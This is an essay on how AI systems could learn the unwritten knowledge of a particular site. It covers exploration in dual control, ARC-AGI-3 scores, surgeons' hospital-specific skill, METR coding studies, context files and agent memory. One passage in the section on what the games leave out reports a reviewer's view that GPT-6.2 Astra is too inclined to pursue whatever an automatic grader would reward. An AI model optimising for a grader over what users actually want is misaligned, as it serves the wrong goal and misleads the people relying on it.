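In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described what he called dual control. A controller's actions steer a machine and also reveal how it responds, but the best action for steering is often a poor one for learning. Feldbaum wanted controllers to take both effects into account. Machine learning researchers use the term *exploration* for acting partly to learn, at the risk of a worse immediate result.

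Suppose the system running the moulding machine assigns a 30 per cent probability to the operators' habit causing the defects. If it does, damp pellets at normal temperature would give 2 per cent defective parts. Otherwise the habit helps, and normal temperature would give 12 per cent. The expected defect rate at normal temperature is therefore 9 per cent, which is worse than the present 8, so a controller that optimises only for the next part will never try it.

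Suppose the factory has 10,000 damp parts still to make. Trying 200 of them at normal temperature causes two extra defects on average. The result will almost certainly show which explanation is right, because there will be about four defects if the habit is the problem and about 24 if it isn't. If the habit is the problem, the factory can then prevent six defects in every hundred of the remaining 9,800 parts. There is a 70 per cent chance that it isn't, so the test prevents 176 later defects on average. If the factory had only 300 damp parts left to make, the same test would prevent an average of 1.8 defects in the last 100 and cause two, so it wouldn't be worth doing.

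Exact dual control is too hard to compute for most real machines, because the controller has to plan for everything it might learn and how each discovery would change its later actions. Engineers usually use approximations, such as adding small random variations to the controls.

An AI that takes over the temperature control also needs something like this. If it copies the operators' rule perfectly, its logs will have the same empty cells as theirs, and even after ten years they will not show whether the rule is right.

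### How well language models explore

Researchers often test exploration with a row of buttons that each pay out with a different, unknown probability. A standard algorithm gives each button the score

average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

and presses the one with the highest. Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often it has pressed that button. After 100 rounds, a button that it has pressed 50 times with an average of 0.5 scores 0.93. A button that it has pressed only five times, with an average of 0.4, scores 1.76, so it tries that one again. Its losses grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as in the bound of Lai and Robbins.

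Early language models were bad at exploring. In 2024 Akshay Krishnamurthy, Keegan Harris and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 problems such as choosing among five buttons, one of which paid out 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when software summarised its past results and the prompt asked it to reason step by step. In most other set-ups, the models often settled on a button early and never went back to the best one.

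Work in 2025 helped explain this. Thomas Schmied and colleagues found that Google's small Gemma 2 models could usually work out which button the standard algorithm would choose, but often pressed the one that had given the best rewards so far. Reinforcement learning made them explore more. Lan Pan, Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson used a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most of the models they tested discovered fewer elements than people did, but OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, discovered more.

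Keegan Harris and Aleksandrs Slivkins found that models were already useful in 2025 for suggesting which actions were worth trying when there were very many possible actions with meaningful descriptions. At the factory, a model could likewise propose testing the temperature before the colour of the pellet bags.

The button problem is also no longer much of an obstacle now that models can write and run programs, since the standard algorithm takes only a few lines of code. It is harder to explore a place where nobody has listed the options or said what counts as success.

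Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, describes a test of this kind with 70 games, each with its own rules. *DiG-bench* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, separates discovering the rules from using them by giving a model the rules in some runs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed only one game when it had the rules, so its failures on the other games came from not discovering them.

### Learning a game without its rules

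The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can use up to five keys and an undo button, or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player must work out what the keys do and what the aim is. A typical game has six or more levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine earlier discoveries.

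*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, explains how the test's designers kept acquired knowledge from helping players. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and no conventions such as green meaning "go". A player needs only ideas such as objects, symmetry, bouncing and the fact that some things pursue goals. The foundation made 135 games and published 25, keeping the harder ones private so that developers could not train on them.

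At launch, at least two of about ten members of the public finished each game on their first attempt, though some players did much worse. In one public game, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, six of ten people finished all seven levels and one finished none. The best AI model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent.

That score does not mean that it finished one game in 200, because the scoring also counts actions. If a typical person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, then

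level score = (h/a)²

with a ceiling of 1.15. The typical person is the median of those who finished the level on first meeting the game. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, which was a stricter standard. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more, in proportion to their number. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives enough detail to work out some cases for a game with five levels:

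| Performance | Game score |
|---|---|
| All five levels, with as many actions as the typical person | 100% |
| All five levels, with twice as many actions | 25% |
| First four levels, with as many actions as the typical person | 67% |
| First four levels, with twice as many actions | 17% |

Squaring the ratio leaves blind search with a score close to zero. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that systematically searched an earlier preview of the games. The preview's rules allowed up to 96,000 steps per game and used the number of actions only to break ties. Under the present formula, a program that needs 5,000 actions where a person needs 50 would score 0.01 per cent on that level. In practice, the foundation would stop the run after 250 actions, five times the human number.

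Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can think for an hour, or try a plan in a simulation it has written, without penalty. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game the model needed. A site owner wants to know something similar when every trial uses up material or disturbs somebody's work.

Scores rose very quickly over the eight months after launch.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
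|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

The figures for the last two models come from two reviews by Mowshowitz (2026). *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes the foundation's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* covers Claude.

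The two setups differ in what the model keeps between turns. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup, which uses features OpenAI built for its own models, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had already shown in July that this difference has a large effect. No leading model had got past the first level of one game in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was kept, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

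TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing one model's adapted score with another's standard score, which TNW and many others had done. It also points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the standard setup.

However, the adapted setup gives the model no hints about the games, and people remember their recent thoughts too. The 100 per cent score is therefore better evidence of whether a model can discover rules by acting, since the standard score also depends on how well the model takes notes. A system that forgets why it ran an experiment may have to repeat it, which would be expensive at a site where each trial uses up a batch of parts.

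ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions taken by the model and by people. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better. The foundation had expected an AI to need more exploration than people even when it succeeded.

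The model did this by writing a compact description of each game in its own shorthand. When it could also run code, it built software as it went. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added the rules of combat when it discovered them, then added the guards' movements. Another program checked its predictions against what happened on screen.

Other researchers had improved weaker models by making them work in this way. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and plan its moves inside it. On the 25 public games, its score rose from 13 to 95 per cent with no change to its weights. But they ran the model again, with more reasoning, on any game where it scored below 80 per cent and kept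 the better result, and a factory might not want to pay for a second run.

The models of early 2026 may have had trouble with the pictures in ARC-AGI-3 as well as with the rules, so some of the early human advantage may have had little to do with exploration. *DiG-bench* includes text versions of five of the public games, and people no longer finished in fewer steps than the models when playing them. This isn't conclusive, because the text versions could not reproduce all the spatial logic.

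Hand-written help, by contrast, carried over badly between games. The foundation hired researchers to build general-purpose software around a model while looking at only three of the public games. One such system raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97 per cent on a variant of another game, but left it at zero on a different one. Later models do not seem to need this kind of help, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to avoid an engineering project at each site.

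A model may have practised on thousands of similar games that its developer generated. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, and it made the private games unlike the public ones partly to reduce the effect. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that even the winning system in the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition, which runs offline, scored 72.56 per cent. Such practice would be a legitimate way to prepare a model to learn new sites, just as the small transformers needed thousands of training rules before they could fit new ones. But the scores would then show fast learning of new rules in a familiar format, with the same grid and the same few buttons every time.

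GPT-6 Astra learned in few actions, but running it was expensive. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game finished.

### What the games leave out

A new site resembles these games in that a newcomer has no complete set of rules, isn't told which experiments are useful, and must combine earlier discoveries to do later work. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is strong evidence that AI can learn such things without slow practice, at least where a trial gives a clear answer.

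The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and a player who presses a key once knows what it does there. At the moulding machine, telling a 90 per cent success rate from a 92 per cent one takes 6,400 trials in all, and choosing experiments well removes only some of them. The foundation itself says that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

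Mistakes also do little harm. A wasted action lowers the score slightly, and the undo button restores the previous state. The factory has no undo button. If a defective part costs £5, the trial of 200 damp parts is worth about £870 on average. But if each part made from damp pellets at normal temperature has a one-in-a-thousand chance of jamming the machine, and a repair costs £20,000, the trial also adds an average of £4,000 in repairs. The system would then do better to leave the temperature alone, even though it wouldn't learn whether the operators are right.

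The system could take a smaller risk by raising the temperature 5 degrees instead of 20. But if the effect is proportional, the defect rate would then fall only from 8 to 6.5 per cent, even if the habit causes all the extra defects. Detecting that fall takes about 4,700 parts at each setting, compared with about 200 for the full change. The smaller test therefore takes time as well as money, unless the factory has an accurate simulation or a spare machine that it can risk damaging.

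The games also change only when the player acts, and the result of each action appears at once. At a real site, results may arrive months later. The player has no colleagues, whereas people in a hospital ward react to what a system does, may change their habits because of it, and must consent before some experiments can start.

Finally, each game has a fixed goal, and the player knows it has reached the goal because the level ends. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra's greatest weakness in ordinary use is working out what the user wants. He describes it as extremely good at hard problems but too inclined to pursue whatever an automatic grader would reward. A system like that might run excellent experiments at the factory but use them to reduce the wrong number. However, Mowshowitz also quotes results from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, in which the model did far better than its rivals on a measure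 of alignment, partly because it asked for permission before acting on healthcare and insurance tasks. He doubts that the measure captures what matters.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the game results impressive and says the key question is how robustly the model can build such descriptions of the world. Results from a deterministic game cannot settle that, because a description that has fit everything so far will usually keep fitting. At a factory, the description also has to work despite worn parts, faulty thermometers and operators who sometimes forget to record things.

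Before it risks damaging the machine, the system could ask the operators why they lower the temperature. One of them may remember what happened when someone didn't lower it.

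## What people at the site know and have not written down

Suppose one operator does remember that a few winters ago a temporary worker left the machine at its normal temperature, and the parts made from damp pellets came out blistered. Getting this answer takes a minute and spoils no parts. If such a memory is four times as likely when the habit prevents defects as when it causes them, the probability that the habit causes defects falls from 30 to about 10 per cent.

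A newcomer to any workplace has to learn many unwritten things, such as why an odd rule exists, who really makes a decision and which requests can wait. How long that takes depends on where the knowledge is.

| Where the knowledge is | Example at the factory | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| In records | The supplier's drying instructions for the plastic | Getting permission to read them |
| In someone's head, and easy to say | One customer's "urgent" orders can wait a week | Realising that there is something to ask |
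| In someone's practice | An operator hears that a mould is about to stick | Waiting for it to happen while the system is listening |
| Nowhere yet | Whether a customer would take a duller finish at a lower price | Making the offer and waiting for the reply |

Hayek's shipper could have told a newcomer about the half-empty ship, but Polanyi's student had to watch the radiologist work to learn to read X-rays. None of them could have said how a customer would answer an offer that nobody had made.

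### Surgeons with more than one hospital

Data on heart surgeons can be used to measure how much of a skilled person's performance does not carry over from one site to another. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied surgeons who operated at several hospitals within a short period. An earlier version, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), covers more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30 per cent of the surgeons worked at two or more hospitals, while the nurses and technicians around them worked for only one.

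This arrangement solves a problem that spoils most studies of people who change jobs. Someone who moves to a new employer also gets older and more experienced, so it is hard to separate the effect of the move from the effect of time. Here the same surgeon, with the same training and total experience, worked in two places in the same three months. Huckman and Pisano fitted the formula

log odds of death = β₀ + β₁H + β₂O + controls

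where H is the number of bypass operations the surgeon did at this hospital in the previous quarter, and O is the number done at other hospitals. The controls include how ill the patient was and the earlier death rates of the surgeon and the hospital.

If practice carried over fully, β₁ and β₂ would be equal. The estimates were −0.0106 for β₁ and −0.0003 for β₂. Ten extra operations at a hospital were associated with about 10 per cent lower odds of death there in the next quarter, while ten extra operations elsewhere were associated with odds less than 1 per cent lower. The second estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 9 per cent lower to 10 per cent higher, so some practice may have carried over. But if all of it had, a gap this large between the estimates would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

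Huckman and Pisano offer two explanations, familiarity and influence. A surgeon who often works with the same team and equipment learns how they behave, and well-practised teams can operate almost without speaking. A surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business may also be able to demand its best anaesthetist. To separate the two, the researchers controlled for the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations, a rough measure of influence. The reduction in the death rate from being one standard deviation busier at the hospital, or about 18 more operations a quarter, then shrank from 0.33 to 0.26 percentage points, compared with an average predicted death rate of 1.8 per cent. Familiarity therefore seems to explain most of the effect, though with this control the difference between the benefits of practice at the hospital and practice elsewhere was no longer statistically significant.

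The study can't show whether surgeons learned to work with a team or suited it from the first day. It also counts recent operations instead of time since arrival, so it doesn't show how many operations a newcomer needs.

The researchers estimate that a surgeon who split operations 60 to 40 between two hospitals and lost 3 per cent of patients would have lost about 2.7 per cent by operating only at the main one. Most of the surgeon's skill carried over, since these surgeons could operate successfully at a second hospital. But the part that did not carry over still matters, because having each of these surgeons operate at only one hospital would have prevented about 12 deaths a year in Pennsylvania.

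More specialised experience may transfer even less well. *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* followed 71 heart and chest surgeons through more than 6,500 procedures in the ten years after a new operation was introduced. Experience with that operation improved their results more than related experience did, but it was also more specific to the hospital where they gained it.

The people at a site also have to get to know a newcomer. A nurse who has worked with a surgeon a hundred times knows which instrument to hold out next, and that knowledge stays with the nurse when the surgeon leaves. An AI could not acquire it by reading or watching, because the people around the AI have to do the learning. However, if the same AI worked at every hospital, a nurse who had got used to it at one could take that experience to the next.

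### What maintainers know about their code

Researchers have studied AI at individual sites most closely in software. A codebase has unusually good records, because the whole product is text and a version history shows who changed each line and when. Even so, skilled outsiders are slow to work in one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that outside contractors took roughly 5 to 19 times as long as the maintainers to fix real problems in METR's own code. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes.

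The AI models of the time failed that job in all 30 attempts, but for a different reason. Contractors often didn't know the tools and had to find out what a particular program was for. The models already had that knowledge, which is the same everywhere, but got lost in the wider context of the codebase.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run by METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

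Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, one of which was unwritten knowledge of the codebase. A developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't pick the right place to make a change. Another described a line that had to stay for compatibility with older versions in an odd case. The developer knew what data would pass through the code, information the model lacked.

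This evidence comes from interviews, and the researchers warn that some of their questions may have prompted the answers. They could not say how much of the 19 per cent was due to unwritten knowledge. The example of the odd line suggests that much of this knowledge is easy to pass on. A one-sentence comment beside the line would have protected it, and the version history might already have recorded why somebody added it.

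The models in that trial are now long out of date, and METR's later results differ. METR's February 2026 update reports a second experiment, begun in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers took 18 per cent less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR has doubts about the size of such estimates, and its own staff gave the lowest.

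Nobody systematically gave the AI the developers' knowledge between the two experiments. If the improvement is real, it probably came mostly from better models and tools, for example because they read more of the code before changing anything. That would mean the codebases already contained much of what the earlier AI had seemed to lack.

Passing the tests is a lower standard than satisfying a maintainer. METR's March 2026 study asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by AI. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Maintainers could reject a change because it didn't do its main job, broke something else or was of poor quality, so unwritten house rules explain at most some of the rejections.

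### Does writing it down help?

The obvious way to give an AI the local knowledge it lacks is to write it down. Many software teams now do this for AI coding agents in a file, often called AGENTS.md, which typically describes the layout of the code, the commands for running tests and the preferred style.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 per cent on average, and files the agents generated lowered it by about 2 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files raised costs by more than 20 per cent because the agents tested and explored more.

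The agents did pay attention to the files. When a file mentioned a particular installation tool, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. But overviews of the code did not help them find the right place to work any sooner, presumably because they could find it by looking through the code. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only what the project doesn't already make clear, such as unusual conventions.

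*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) used 17 tasks from three projects and hid the tests from the agents. The table gives the share of attempts that passed.

| Agent | No file | File always in the input | Wiki pages to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53% | 56% | 56% |
| Codex | 59% | 57% | 53% |

With so few tasks, even a true difference of 30 points would have had only a 57 per cent chance of being statistically significant. The failures are more informative than the averages. Khatri found that attempts that nearly succeeded failed for lack of skill. In one, the agent was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that waited for a failure and then tried again, a mistake that no fact about the project would have prevented.

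One project's file did help Claude Code by warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about ten minutes sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, and Codex showed no such gain. But an outsider can otherwise learn this kind of fact only by wasting the time. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), which measured time and text produced, also found that agents finished faster with a file.

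These experiments are weaker evidence about unwritten knowledge than they appear to be. Gloaguen and colleagues found many of the original requests too vague to test, so they had an AI rewrite every request as a precise specification, using the finished solution as a guide. The task description could therefore tell the agent whatever a maintainer had known about the purpose of the change. Both studies used automatic tests to measure success, so a file that taught an agent to write code the maintainers liked would have got no credit for that. Neither study let the agent ask a maintainer questions, as any new colleague would.

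### Reading the archive and asking about the rest

Patel's AI employee starts by reading all of a company's messages and shared files, which Patel thinks would take minutes. Suppose the factory and its offices have 200 staff, who each write 1,000 words a day, 250 days a year. Together they would write 50 million words a year, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about two working years to read them. Copies of a model can split the reading between them, so AI can shorten this part of a newcomer's learning.

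A system can also use an archive to work out things that nobody deliberately recorded. It can find out who decides on discounts by looking for the person whose reply usually ends the discussion, and which "urgent" orders matter by checking what happened when one was late. If a strange packaging rule first appears the week after a customer returned a lorryload of cracked parts, the system can make a good guess at the reason.

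But people write least about what everyone around them already knows. They settle many things by phone or beside the machine, and a surgical team writes down almost nothing about how it works together. An archive also records only the choices people made, so causes can be hard to separate in it, as they were in the temperature logs.

The system can ask people at the site about habits that neither general knowledge nor the messages explain. If it finds 200 of these in the archive and each takes three minutes to explain, the answers take ten hours, or one hour from each of ten people. This works only for habits that look odd. The laboratory with the different cut-off had slides like everyone else's, so nothing there would have prompted a question. A broader question, such as "What do new people here usually get wrong?", can help in such cases. It takes a minute to answer, and the system can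 ask it without suspecting that the cut-off is different.

The answers may be wrong, because people often explain a habit long after they or someone else adopted it. The operator's blistered parts may have come from a machine the factory has since replaced. The system should therefore give an answer some weight but still watch the results.

### Choices that nobody has made yet

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most important tasks there is nothing to read or ask for. He says that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies have no records to practise on. The internet is full of writing about how to negotiate or run a company, but it contains hardly any step-by-step records of people doing these things. Reed compares learning from such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the exception,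 because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. Reed uses this argument against the idea that an AI could become superintelligent at everything by improving itself inside a data centre.

Reed argues that better sample efficiency would not solve this, because a learner that needs a thousand times less data still needs some. Simulation would not solve it either, because a simulator would need to know what people want. Reed takes this point from Hayek and extends it, arguing that facts about what customers prefer don't exist until customers choose, so better data collection could not find them beforehand. He therefore expects AI to become broadly superhuman only through slow and expensive work in the real economy.

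The point about choices is correct in a narrow form. Suppose a developer asks Bristol's planning committee to approve a type of housing that the city has never had. The members may not know how they will vote until they have heard the objections, so no amount of reading or questioning beforehand can reveal the decision.

Sample efficiency can still help, though Reed concludes that it cannot. New choices resemble old ones, so a system that knows how the members voted on student flats, and how other councils treated the new type, might be 80 per cent sure of the result. Once the votes begin, a more efficient learner also sees the pattern much sooner. If six such applications arrive each year, a learner that needs two decisions waits four months, while one that needs fifty waits more than eight years.

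In several of Reed's examples, too, the facts exist but nobody has recorded them. People close funding rounds every week, and a company could record them doing it. Reed accepts that an AI developer might build factories and hire workers to wear cameras, but he expects this to be slow and costly, which is a weaker objection than saying that the data don't exist.

His argument applies less strongly to a single site than to an isolated data centre. He argues that AI must work in real places to get the contact with reality it needs. A system at a factory already has that contact, and his argument doesn't establish how long it must stay there before it works well. He also doubts that anyone could design a very good learning algorithm without varied real problems to test it on, but AI companies already have a great many customers, so they don't have to develop their algorithms in isolation.

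### One buyer and forty suppliers

Forethought would answer Reed with its plan to record a thousand people in each job for four months. For skills specific to one role, it relies on shadowing the person who does the job, and accepts that this is slower.

Learning what the factory's only buyer knows might take much longer. She deals with 40 suppliers, and has learned that one delivers late every August and that another will always find extra stock if she calls the owner. Suppose each supplier causes problems at random, twice a year on average, and the system learns what it needs to know about a supplier by watching her handle one problem. The share of suppliers it has learned about after t years is then 1 − e^(−2t), which is 49 per cent after four months and 86 per cent after a year.

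Recording a thousand other buyers over the same four months would teach the system a great deal about buying, including how to read a contract, compare quotes and recognise an excuse. It might also learn about some of the 40 suppliers, if they sell to companies in the recordings. For the other suppliers, the figures stay at 49 and 86 per cent. Patel expects similar diminishing returns when AI systems learn from use, with the first thousand AI consultants learning a great deal and the next thousand less. Such pooled learning runs out of general lessons long before it covers local details like the owner who finds extra stock.

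She can also tell the system what she knows. Talking about each of the 40 suppliers for 15 minutes would take her ten hours. Suppose she covers 28 of them adequately but forgets something important about the other 12. Four months of shadowing would then fill about half of those gaps, and the system would be well informed about 34 suppliers. Shadowing alone would take 11 months to get that far.

Her old messages might make even the shadowing unnecessary. Over five years, nearly every supplier will have caused at least one problem. If she dealt with those problems by email, the system could read on its first day how she handled each one. If she always used the telephone, it has to talk to her or wait for new problems to come up. So the same job can take an afternoon or most of a year to learn, depending on whether she used email or the telephone.

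The system cannot learn from the buyer or her messages how a supplier would respond to something new, such as a two-year fixed-price contract. Even the supplier may not know. The system could offer the contract to all 40 suppliers on the same day, but the offers would not be harmless experiments, because any supplier that accepted would hold the factory to the contract. The suppliers might also behave differently if they knew they were dealing with an AI. Reed credits Herbie Bradley with the broader point that the tasks in an economy may shift in response to AI.

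If the buyer retires before anyone has shadowed her or asked her about the suppliers, her successor, human or AI, will have to learn their habits from the suppliers themselves.

### Who will let the system look?

Everything so far assumes that people cooperate. Forethought observes that companies are now so unwilling to share their data that the winning sales pitch for business AI is a promise never to train on it.

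A factory that refuses to send data back for training can still let a system learn at the site, either by reading the factory's archive in context or by keeping notes on the factory's own computers. The system can then use what it has learned about the factory's suppliers, but the developer's next model will not have learned from the factory's experience, so no one else benefits. A ban on reading the archive at all would limit learning at the site much more. Some companies will need at least a partial ban, because their messages contain medical details, complaints about colleagues and legal advice.

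Forethought also suggests that companies might sell their data. An AI trained on a company's data could be worth more across the whole economy than the company could ever earn alone, so a developer could offer more than the company's total expected future profits, perhaps in the developer's own shares. Forethought concedes that owners may prefer to keep running their business or hold out for a better price. Reed thinks organisations with such data have far more power than they realise and should use it.

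Both are about knowledge that would be valuable elsewhere. But the buyer's knowledge of her 40 suppliers is worth little to a factory that doesn't use them, so the company has less reason to guard it from most outsiders. The exceptions are competitors that use the same suppliers, and the suppliers themselves, who would like to know the highest price she is prepared to pay.

The buyer may refuse to take part if the system is going to replace her, since the ten hours of conversation would help it do so. Her employer can order her to attend, but it cannot easily tell whether she has failed to mention the owner who finds extra stock. It would do better to promise her another job, or agree to pay her for what she knows, before the questions start.

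Suppliers and customers are under no such orders. A supplier that knows the lowest price it would accept has good reason to name a higher one, so the system can't learn that price by asking. It has to make offers and see which ones the supplier turns down, and if it pushes too hard, the supplier may sell its stock to someone else.

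## Keeping what was learned and showing that it is enough

After ten hours of conversation with the buyer, the system has learned the habits of most of her suppliers. It will lose that knowledge when the session ends unless something saves it. Some of it may disappear sooner, because software often replaces a long history with a summary when the context fills up. Patel complains that Claude Code, a coding agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests doing what people do, which is to write the reason in a comment beside the code.

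### Four ways to keep it

The system can carry the whole record forward, so nothing is lost in rewriting it. Ten hours of speech is about 90,000 words, which fits in a million-token context. But the model has to process the record again in every session. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, compared this approach with several more compact kinds of memory. In each of three domains, the best compact memory gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much improvement per dollar as the full record.

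Written notes take less compute to reread, but the writer can leave out something that matters later. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, gave two small open models, Llama and Qwen, 48 invented histories and asked 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so the models could not guess them. When the models relied on notes, about 80 per cent of the lost accuracy came from facts missing from the notes. When they searched the original text instead, about 81 per cent of the loss came from searches that missed the right passage.

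Retrieval also has trouble with facts that change. Mishra and Mishra told agents a fact in one session, such as an agreed refund, revised it in a later one, and then set a task that needed the latest version. With retrieval, agents succeeded between 30 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model, because searches returned the old and new values together, with nothing to show which was newer. With methods that overwrote old facts, or rewrote a summary after each session, agents succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time. In one set of runs, retrieval supplied the right value 55 times, but the agent acted on it only 30 times. The agents ran on 2025 models, but a smaller test with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same pattern.

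Updating a model's weights can give it skills that notes cannot hold, but it can also damage what the model already knew, because that knowledge is stored in the same weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) recounts a 1989 finding that training a network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned first. For example, a model fine-tuned on a month of the buyer's emails might get better at chasing late deliveries but worse at reading drawings.

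Engineers limit forgetting from weight updates by training only a small set of added weights, as in LoRA, or by replay, which means training again on stored examples. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores an agent's attempts and trains on them while the agent keeps working. On one adversarial task, the updated model did better in later scenarios and forgot less than a model that learned in context. One task cannot show that this holds generally, but it does show that updating weights doesn't always cause more forgetting than learning in context.

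### Passing the notes to the next model

Prosaic continual learning, proposed in 2026, would store what a model learns at a site as text, without updating its weights there. After each task, the model writes a few short notes that every later session starts with, such as which language the company prefers. It also writes longer documentation that later sessions can look up. When the developer releases a better model, it takes over the notes and documentation, shortens them and continues from there. The model's general ability improves through the developer's ordinary training.

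The proposal includes a rough estimate of how long the space for notes would last. If a context holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them, 500,000 remain for notes. Ten tasks a day, with 1,000 tokens of notes each, would fill that space in 50 days, and by then a new model might be ready to compress the notes. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last more than a year. Developers could also train models to write better notes by rewarding them for how well a fresh copy performs with those notes on both similar and quite different work.

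A model may do better or worse with another model's notes than with its own. When Goyal and Ray had Qwen and Llama read each other's notes, Llama's accuracy rose by 9.9 points and Qwen's fell by 13.3. This is probably because Qwen took better notes. In an earlier check, its notes kept 85.6 per cent of the relevant evidence, compared with 64.5 per cent for Llama's. Facts stored in a fixed format, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", transferred almost perfectly. Goyal and Ray also tried to repair inherited notes. Without the original history, the repaired notes never reached 90 per cent of the performance of fresh notes. With the history, they reached that level in 34 of 48 cases in one direction of transfer. A factory that wants to change models later should therefore keep the buyer's actual words as well as the notes.

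Larger models seem to work well with skills collected by smaller ones. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that skills collected by a mid-sized model raised Claude Opus 5's score on a retail customer-service test by 15.6 points. On an airline test, where Opus 5 already scored close to 90, the gain was one point.

Even a perfect memory contains nothing about a new job on the first day. Critics object that remembering a long history is a different ability from coping with an unfamiliar job at the start, and that coping might require reinforcement learning on whatever obscure things the job involves. Patel also doubts that written instructions are enough to pass on a skill. He thinks nobody would learn the saxophone from a teacher who sent each student away at the first mistake and wrote instructions for the next one. Mowshowitz is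 less sure, because a model can consult millions of words of instructions, write its own tools and restart from the same state any number of times. He is confident that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone, and such a program would be a note that contains a skill.

Critics are right that notes cannot help before the system has learned something to write down. Its first day at a site therefore depends on its prior knowledge and how quickly it learns within a session. After that, good notes let it build on what it has learned instead of starting over each day. Notes from other sites might improve the first day, but they can also mislead. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that moving a skill for handling PDF files from one professional role to another lowered performance by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

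### What memory adds over a long run of work

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested whether AI systems get better at a job as they do more of it. They ran each system both with its accumulated experience and with a fresh start at every problem, then calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

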